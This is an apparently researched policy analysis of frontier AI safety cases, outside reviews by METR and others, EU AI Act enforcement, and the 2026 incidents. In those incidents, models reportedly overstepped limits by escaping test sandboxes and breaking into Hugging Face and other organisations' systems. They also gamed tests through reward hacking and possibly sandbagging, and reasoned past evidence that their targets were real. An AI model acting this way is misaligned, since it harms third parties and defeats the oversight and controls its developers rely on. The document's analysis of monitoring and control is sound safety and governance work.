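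1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is what the model knows about itself and its surroundings, such as whether anyone is monitoring it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

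The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The argument also has some redundancy, since the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. But a model that deliberately underperformed on the tests could appear to lack both, and the reviewers point out that Google DeepMind did not prove that this hadn't happened.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on proxy tasks to show that it lacked the abilities. The company cited expert consensus for the claim that harm requires situational awareness, but the reviewers found that its two sources supported only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

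Google DeepMind based its claim that harm requires exceptional stealth on an analogy with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of a top human. The company labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, with no formal threat model or worked examples.

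The analogy with employees has some force, because companies trust thousands of people with sensitive systems, usually without serious harm. But AI models work much faster than people, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more output than anyone could realistically check. An employee planning sabotage would also usually have to act alone and would risk prison.

### What the external reviewers found

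Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months. They had only limited contact with Google DeepMind. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who build a safety case and want it to succeed.

The reviewers first found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The company had written in other work that society should decide which harms count as severe. That view is reasonable, but without a definition nobody can tell which events would prove the claim wrong. The reviewers had to define the term themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

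The setting was also unclear. Google DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own research staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps with experiments in one laboratory has far fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that helps write updates for Android, which has billions of users.

The company also did not specify what "the model" included. In practice, employees would use it with tools, stored memory, access rights and monitoring. The reviewers drew up a plausible system with 11 components, but Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other components could make up for abilities that the model lacked in the tests. For example, the memory and instructions could give it a lot of information about its surroundings, and the model could combine many harmless-looking actions into a harmful one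 without needing exceptional stealth for any of them.

The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

Google DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but it specified no measurable sign that would end this period early. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people think contribute to stealth, but they also make a model more useful to customers. The company would therefore spend those four months trying to improve some of the abilities that its argument relied on the model lacking.

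Google DeepMind had itself listed several possible defeaters, or reasons the safety case might fail, and judged that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had not estimated the risk these defeaters left or explained why that risk was acceptable. They also argued that tests of a finished model are not enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and oversees it, since aviation and nuclear regulators would never accept product tests alone.

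These standards may be too strict for this document. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, so it was probably not just research. If it was mainly research, the missing engineering records matter less, but the undefined harm and the weak analogy would still be problems.

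The reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had presented its argument clearly and designed thoughtful evaluations, and they commended the company for making those evaluations public. They found the argument unusually open about its structure and some of its weak points compared with most published justifications for frontier models. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to the company in particular.

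Google DeepMind does not appear to have answered the criticisms publicly, although it had a chance to comment on a draft. One of its researchers, Mary Phuong, had clarified the main claim before the review began. The reviewers understood from this that the company had deliberately worded the claim broadly, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the argument depends on how good the oversight is, and Google DeepMind hardly described it.

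### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. One estimate put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

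In both cases, staff with legitimate access to an important system made one bad change without needing stealth, and the usual checks failed to catch it. A misaligned model with similar access might only have to make a harmful change that looked like an honest mistake.

Only the CrowdStrike outage was clearly severe by the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion. Both accidents happened at other companies, and Google may check its updates more carefully than they did. But the safety case doesn't describe Google's checks, so this possibility doesn't answer the objection.

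Google DeepMind could narrow its claim to harms that require a long campaign of sabotage, in which a model would probably need to avoid detection many times. The narrower claim would be more convincing, but it would leave out harm from a single action. Anthropic (2025) made this distinction in a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company or a government. Anthropic found strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to act reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less about harms from single actions.

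### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer than Google DeepMind's safety case, and its argument is more elaborate. Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. It also argues that its list of threats is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

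Anthropic lists several ways in which it could be wrong. The first is that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. This doubt affects much of the argument, because if a model could hide bad behaviour well, it would matter much less that Anthropic's alignment tests had found none.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

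They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument can reach a true conclusion and still give readers little reason to believe it. In a hypothetical case, suppose a reader is already 90% sure that the risk is low, and the company's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Seeing that rating should raise the reader's confidence only to about 91%.

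How long the risk stays low depends on why it is low. If good alignment training or monitoring kept Anthropic's models safe, some of that protection might carry over to a more capable successor, but if they were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the protection weakens as models become more capable. METR's reason resembles Google DeepMind's argument in this respect, and a company relying on it would have to make its case again for each stronger model.

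Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't include. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

METR had much better access when it examined the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company could therefore assess the current danger correctly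 but still misjudge how close it was to the point where it had promised to take more care.

METR had raised similar objections earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had clearly presented its evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but criticised the strength of its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which suggests that outside review can at least improve the written argument.

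METR saw more evidence for its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), than for its October review. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR about evidence they can't see, whereas they can follow all of its reasoning in the October review. METR negotiated the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

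### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Reviewers can check whether a safety case supports its claim, but somebody has to decide whether the claimed level of risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the provider writes its own acceptance criteria and the AI Office can challenge them. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of risk tolerance to policymakers. They sketch a system in which developers estimate their risks, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

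Aviation regulators require designers of large passenger aircraft to show that a catastrophic system failure is "extremely improbable", which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can work towards such a figure because they know how often many components fail. AI developers have no comparable records for catastrophes, and their models change much faster than aircraft do.

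AI developers therefore mostly describe risk in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader might take this to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance, and another a one-in-a-million chance. When Anthropic later moved from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

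Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid giving a number, because an estimate with a range as wide as the one for ransomware damage often can't show whether a model meets a limit. A provider could still publish the limit and admit that it doesn't know whether the model meets it. A cautious regulator would then look at the upper end of the range.

Publicity is probably another reason providers describe risk with words like "low" instead of numbers. A provider that accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model would kill 1,000 people would be accepting one death a year on average. Many industries accept worse, but few companies would want that statement quoted in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Describing the same risk as "low" would attract much less attention.

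A number would also make it easier to see when a company had relaxed its standards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that fixed rules become outdated in this field, but if the people who want to release a model can also revise the definition of acceptable risk, they will be tempted to make it fit the model.

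Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. He also notes that Anthropic reports both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk that the company adds to what would exist without it. Both measures are useful, but marginal risk could be low just because everyone else's models are dangerous too.

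In the election scenario, the provider chose the limit of 450 lost votes, although the voters would bear the loss. An election authority might object that 200 votes decided a recent seat. The limit also applies to a single campaign and doesn't account for how likely a campaign is. If ten groups each ran a campaign, the provider could meet its limit every time while the country lost 4,500 votes. A complete limit would cover all campaigns in an election and state how sure the provider must be of staying below it.

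### The Nimrod safety case

A company can have a safety case and still not understand its risks. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

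*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. It found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a "tickbox" exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work when it should not have.

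Something similar could easily happen with AI. Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to a frontier model, so a provider's staff may assume that the next model is safe and write the argument afterwards. The Code could make this worse by requiring a justification from every signatory, including those that have already decided to release. Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case helps people understand a risk only if the organisation doesn't treat it as a "compliance deliverable". The Nimrod's safety case had an outside adviser, so hiring a reviewer isn't enough unless the reviewer checks the work and can refuse to endorse it.

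Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that people writing them would look for dangers instead of reassurance. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation itself. AI providers already write their own, but Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. Some of that length is useful, because METR could hardly have found the report's weak points from a two-page summary. A provider could put the claim, the premises and the main doubts on the first few pages and attach the evidence.

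An AI Office official could also check in a short interview whether a provider's managers understand their own argument by asking the person who approved the release which premise is weakest. In the election scenario, a manager who had read the safety case would probably mention the 100,000 conversations.

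## When incidents show that an assessment no longer holds

The election scenario's safety case depends on the figure of 100,000 conversations. If a group conducts many more than that, the argument for releasing the model may fail, so a manager who knows the figure can tell when to reopen the case. Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, signatories should write such conditions into the Model Report in advance, and under Measure 7.6 they must update the report when one occurs.

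With the safety case's invented figures, the group would reach the provider's limit of 450 extra lost votes at 150,000 conversations. The provider could therefore write that its justification no longer holds if linked accounts hold more than 150,000 conversations, or if a monthly retest shows that the safeguards stop fewer than the 85% its tier requires. Staff can check both conditions, but nobody would know whether a condition such as "significant changes in the risk environment" had been met.

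OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it documents "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which is almost exactly the Code's wording. It gives three examples of what could undermine its reasons for accepting a risk: further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. All three closely follow examples in the Code and would fit any provider's model. Leaving the conditions for a particular model out of a general summary isn't a breach, because they belong in its Model Report. But outsiders can't tell which finding about a given model would make OpenAI reconsider whether to accept a risk.

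### What triggers an update

Samwald and colleagues give five examples of grounds for updating a Model Report:

- One of the conditions named in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for example through further training or new tools.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
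- New findings undermine the earlier tests or suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the provider changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them, and then normally five business days to give the AI Office the approved update.

Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, even if nothing on the list has happened. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. A campaign in the month before an election could begin and end between two updates, so providers can't rely on the six-month schedule alone.

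OpenAI's public wording is narrower than the Code's. The company will "determine whether to update" every six months, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. If a model began to behave more recklessly, or was connected to a messaging service, without becoming more capable, OpenAI's exception to updating would still apply even though the Code's would not.

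Each update must include a changelog that explains what changed and why. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a public report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, shows how useful this can be. Three days after publishing it in April, Anthropic clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system, so readers could see which evidence had become weaker.

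### Near misses and monitoring

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In the election scenario, the provider might close a group's accounts after 140,000 conversations, a week before the vote. The group would have stayed within the limit of 450 votes, but the provider would have learned that its assumption of 100,000 conversations was wrong, which it would miss if it recorded only successful campaigns.

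A signatory may also have to review its whole Framework after near misses, instead of waiting for the review due every 12 months. Each review must list any cases where the signatory didn't follow the Framework and explain why.

Signatories must monitor their models' behavior and effects after release to notice these events. The Code suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of usage. Companies that sell products built on their own model must also monitor the model in those products. Signatories must usually give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

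Signatories have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health. These periods start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider with poor monitoring therefore learns about incidents late and can report them late without missing a deadline.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The model was mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the solutions elsewhere.

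From 10 July, copies of the model ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, moved some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The research model also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

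Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

There had been earlier warnings: in late May, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the models' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know the significance of what the team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that, a day before the announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI had paused that model.

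### Anthropic's models on outside systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, much as the Code provides for when an incident involves a similar model. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding, although Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access.

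In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

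Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a case from January 2026. Staff found the case in August while preparing records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the exercise. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions. US government agencies ran some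 of the websites involved. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models had reasoned their way around evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. This change matters for any risk assessment because disconnecting a test from the internet corrects the security problem but leaves the faults in every copy of the model.

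### What the companies had foreseen

OpenAI had foreseen this type of event in general terms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published nearly eight weeks before the announcement, defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls or acting in ways that would be theft if a person did them. It also names the relevant safeguard, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in an isolated environment with limited outward connections. The sentence appears under insider threats, and OpenAI doesn't say what it would do if the isolation failed, beyond a general plan for investigating and containing incidents.

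The older *Preparedness Framework* came closer in one respect, because it described a model with strong hacking skills getting around OpenAI's technical controls, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. But OpenAI required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only once a model reached the Critical threshold. In August, after the incident, the company warned that its upcoming model Astra might be at that level for cybersecurity.

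Anthropic's own April report noted that Mythos Preview had shown "a willingness to perform misaligned actions" to complete tasks. The report also described monitoring of the company's internal coding agents. But the incidents happened in tests run with an outside partner, and Anthropic later admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations.

A provider should also reopen an assessment if something it excluded turns out to contribute to the risk. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic left out "test-hardcoding", in which a model writes code that passes a test without solving the problem. Anthropic now suspects that models learned some of their recklessness by cheating in training. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while none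 of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This evidence is suggestive and comes from one artificial model, and leaving test-hardcoding out of a report on sabotage was reasonable in 2025.

### Judging documents after the event

Any safety document looks vague once readers know what happened. No provider could have named Hugging Face as a possible target or described a software flaw that nobody had discovered. If regulators demanded such predictions, companies would write hundreds of unlikely scenarios and still fail to predict the next incident.

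It is fairer to judge an assessment by the step that failed. A provider that relies on keeping a model inside a test environment should say so, name the safeguard that keeps it there, and explain what it will do if that safeguard fails. The table applies this standard to the incidents.

| Step that failed | What the company had written beforehand | What it reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping OpenAI's models isolated | An isolated environment with limited outward connections | Its monitors of the models' reasoning didn't run on these tests |
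| Acting on warnings at OpenAI | A plan for assessing incidents and notifying the right teams | Leaders in July didn't know the significance of what a team had seen in May |
| Keeping Claude offline in a partner's tests | Monitoring of internal coding agents | It had relied largely on the test environment's settings |
| Getting Claude to stop at the limits of its task | A warning that a model would misbehave to complete tasks | The same tendency contributed to the incidents |

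The standard doesn't require much foresight. Suppose OpenAI had written that if a model reached the internet without permission, it would stop all similar tests until it understood why. The events of late May would have met that condition, whatever method the models had used, about six weeks before the models reached Hugging Face.

The same sentence would have helped Anthropic much less, because nobody there knew that the tests were online. One incident went unnoticed from January to August. A condition is useful only if someone is watching for it, so a provider should also state what monitoring would detect it. In the UK institute's test, the condition would not have applied, because the testers had allowed internet access. The step that failed there was keeping the model within its task.

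OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same events is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new one.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed its largest training runs and paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

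On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework for them.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the research safeguards. Models are trained without internet access, a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. These rules state what happens if isolation fails, which the May document did not.

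Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It built a tool that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep cyber tests offline by default, to verify this before each evaluation, and to check that the task can be solved. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

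Anthropic had also raised its rating of misalignment risk in its August Risk Report. The company promised to say more about security in its next report, which could address METR's later doubts about Anthropic's monitoring.

### Whether the duties cover unreleased models

The AI Office has asked both companies for information, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

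The Act's text strongly supports Scannell. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, and under Recital 97 their duties apply once they have done so. The official's argument depends on the effects of an escape, but a model that breaks out of a test does not seem to have been placed on the market.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines two other ways that a model used internally might count as placed on the market. The provider might place it on the market by building it into an AI system for internal use, or the term might include making a model available for business use in the Union, even within the provider's own company. Either reading could cover a model that helps staff write software. A model that the company is only testing looks much more like research, which the Act excludes.

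Signatories of the Code have promised more than the narrow reading requires. They agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But the Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so these promises can't extend the Act's scope. They are also hard to apply to a research model that will never have a release date or a Model Report.

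The rule on similar models may partly close this gap. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident. Once GPT-5.6 Sol is on the EU market, the AI Office can ask whether the incident undermines the justification in that model's report, without first deciding whether the Act covers the research model.

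## How a regulator can trace risks to evaluations and mitigations

In autumn 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after that summer's incidents. Either company could truthfully reply that it had strengthened its safeguards, but that would not show whether the changes deal with the right risk. To find out, an official has to trace that risk through the company's documents to a test, a safeguard and a decision. The official should also trace each test and safeguard back to a risk, and documents that allow tracing in both directions have traceability.

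The Code doesn't require providers to draw up such a trace, but a signatory's Framework and Model Report should contain nearly all the material for one. Outsiders can attempt a trace from a system card, though it will usually have more gaps.

### Tracing forward from a stated risk

The official fills in nine entries, in order, for one risk. The table shows these entries for the invented election scenario, with the same invented figures as before.

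| Link | Entry for the invented election scenario | Where the official should find it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Harmful manipulation of voters | Model Report |
| Scenario | A group with a modest budget and ordinary paid access talks voters out of voting in the month before an election | Model Report |
| Evaluation | A trial in which 15,000 volunteers per group vote on how to spend real money | Model Report |
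| Result | The model keeps 1.5 percentage points more people from voting than older tools do, or 2.5 at the upper end of the range | Model Report |
| Tier | Tier 2, from 0.4 to 3 points, which requires safeguards that stop at least 85% of conversations under evasion | Framework |
| Mitigation | Account checks, refusals and monitoring | Both documents |
| Test of the mitigation | The safeguards stop 88% of conversations when testers with the group's skills try to evade them | Model Report |
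| Decision | Release with the messaging connection, because the model would cost at most 300 extra votes and the limit is 450 | Model Report |
| Responsible person | The head of safety, who approved the release and can switch off the connection | Framework, for the role |

A full column proves very little by itself, so the official has to compare each entry with the one before it and check that both concern the same actor, model version and conditions. They do in this table, where the trial measures whether the model can keep people from voting, the tiers use the same unit as the trial, and the testers tried to evade the safeguards, as tier 2 requires.

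The figure of 300 still assumes that the group holds no more than 100,000 conversations, and the safety case contained no evidence for that limit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the provider now caps each paid account at 500 conversations a month, and testers with the group's budget manage to open 140 accounts before the account checks stop them. The group could then hold about 70,000 conversations before the election. This step needs its own trace because it has its own test and safeguard. The assumption that the group falls back on older tools is still unsupported, so the official should leave its evidence cell blank and ask about it.

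Measure 8.1 of the Code requires providers to allocate four separate responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider could fill the cell in the last row by giving all four to the head of safety, but then the person who approved the release would also check whether the approval was sound.

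### Tracing backward from tests and safeguards

A forward trace starts from the risks, so it misses any evaluation that isn't tied to a risk. For the backward trace, the official lists every evaluation and safeguard in the Model Report and asks which step of which scenario each one addresses.

The invented provider's test of 12,000 election-related requests would fail here because it doesn't correspond to any step in the scenario. The provider may have good reasons to keep the test, but the official shouldn't count it as evidence about this group.

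Backward traces are most useful when a provider weakens a safeguard that several risks share. Suppose the provider relaxes its account checks because its cyber scenarios no longer depend on them. The cyber traces would show no problem, and only someone who started from the account checks would notice that the limit of 140 accounts in the election scenario also depended on them.

Tracing risks to mitigations would help a regulator examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI reported in the system card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relied mainly on its alignment, and wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. An official could list every risk for which OpenAI had counted on reading the model's reasoning and ask what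 had replaced that safeguard in each case. The Commission seems interested in the same problem, since its questions to the two companies, according to Uuk, also cover reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### Breaking one link

Suppose the invented provider instead reported in its Model Report that the safeguards stop 94% of conversations. Every cell in the table would still be full, and 94% is well above the required 85%. An official who only checked for missing entries would approve the report.

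According to the test description, the testers sent ordinary requests and never tried to evade the safeguards. Tier 2 requires the safeguards to stop 85% of conversations under evasion, so the report contains no evidence that the model meets that tier. If the safeguards still stopped only 40% of conversations under evasion, as they did before the provider strengthened them, the extra lost votes could reach 2,500 × 60%, or 1,500, which is more than three times the limit.

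The error also invalidates the rows below it. The provider based its decision on an estimate of at most 300 extra lost votes. It calculated that estimate from the stop rate under evasion, and it no longer has a figure for that rate. The head of safety may have approved the release in good faith after seeing only the 94% figure.

A gap like this doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The provider may have the right test but not have published it, so the official should first ask for it.

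| Gap | Question for the provider |
|---|---|
| A risk has no scenario | Who would cause this harm, with which version of the model, and to whom? |
| A scenario has no evaluation | Which step did you estimate without testing, and what is the estimate based on? |
| An evaluation doesn't match its scenario | How did the test conditions differ from the scenario, and did that make the model look safer? |
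| A result leads to no tier | What result would have put the model in the next tier, and when did you set that figure? |
| A tier requires no particular mitigation | What would you have done differently if the model had been one tier lower? |
| A mitigation has no suitable test | Who tried to get around it, for how long and with what access? |
| A decision doesn't follow from the results | What result would have stopped the release? |
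| A decision has no responsible person | Who approved it, and who could have refused? |
| A test or safeguard serves no stated risk | What would become more dangerous if you dropped it? |

A provider should answer the regulator's questions by citing records that existed before the regulator asked. If the provider needs three weeks to work out who approved a release, the delay suggests a weakness in its governance, even if it eventually names someone.

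### What the AI Office can demand

Signatories have already promised the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, with at least five random samples per evaluation and more on request. The powers in the Act apply to all providers, including those that have not signed.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. In the broken example, an official could use it to get the testers' instructions and the full record of their conversations, and to ask the provider to fill in the traces.

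If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers' access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Otherwise, the provider could watch the tests and might adjust the model to pass them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

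Under Article 93, the Commission can request corrective measures, from stronger mitigations to withdrawing the model from the market. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to give it access to a model.

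Before fining a provider for a breach, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures based on an apparent breach, including keeping a model off the market, but only before it opens formal proceedings. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, called this restriction arbitrary because investigations take a long time and a danger could emerge halfway through, but the Commission kept it.

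### Dialogues and requests up to December 2026

The AI Office has mostly used milder methods. Since August 2025 it has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". It planned to continue them after its enforcement powers began and to reserve those powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

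The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

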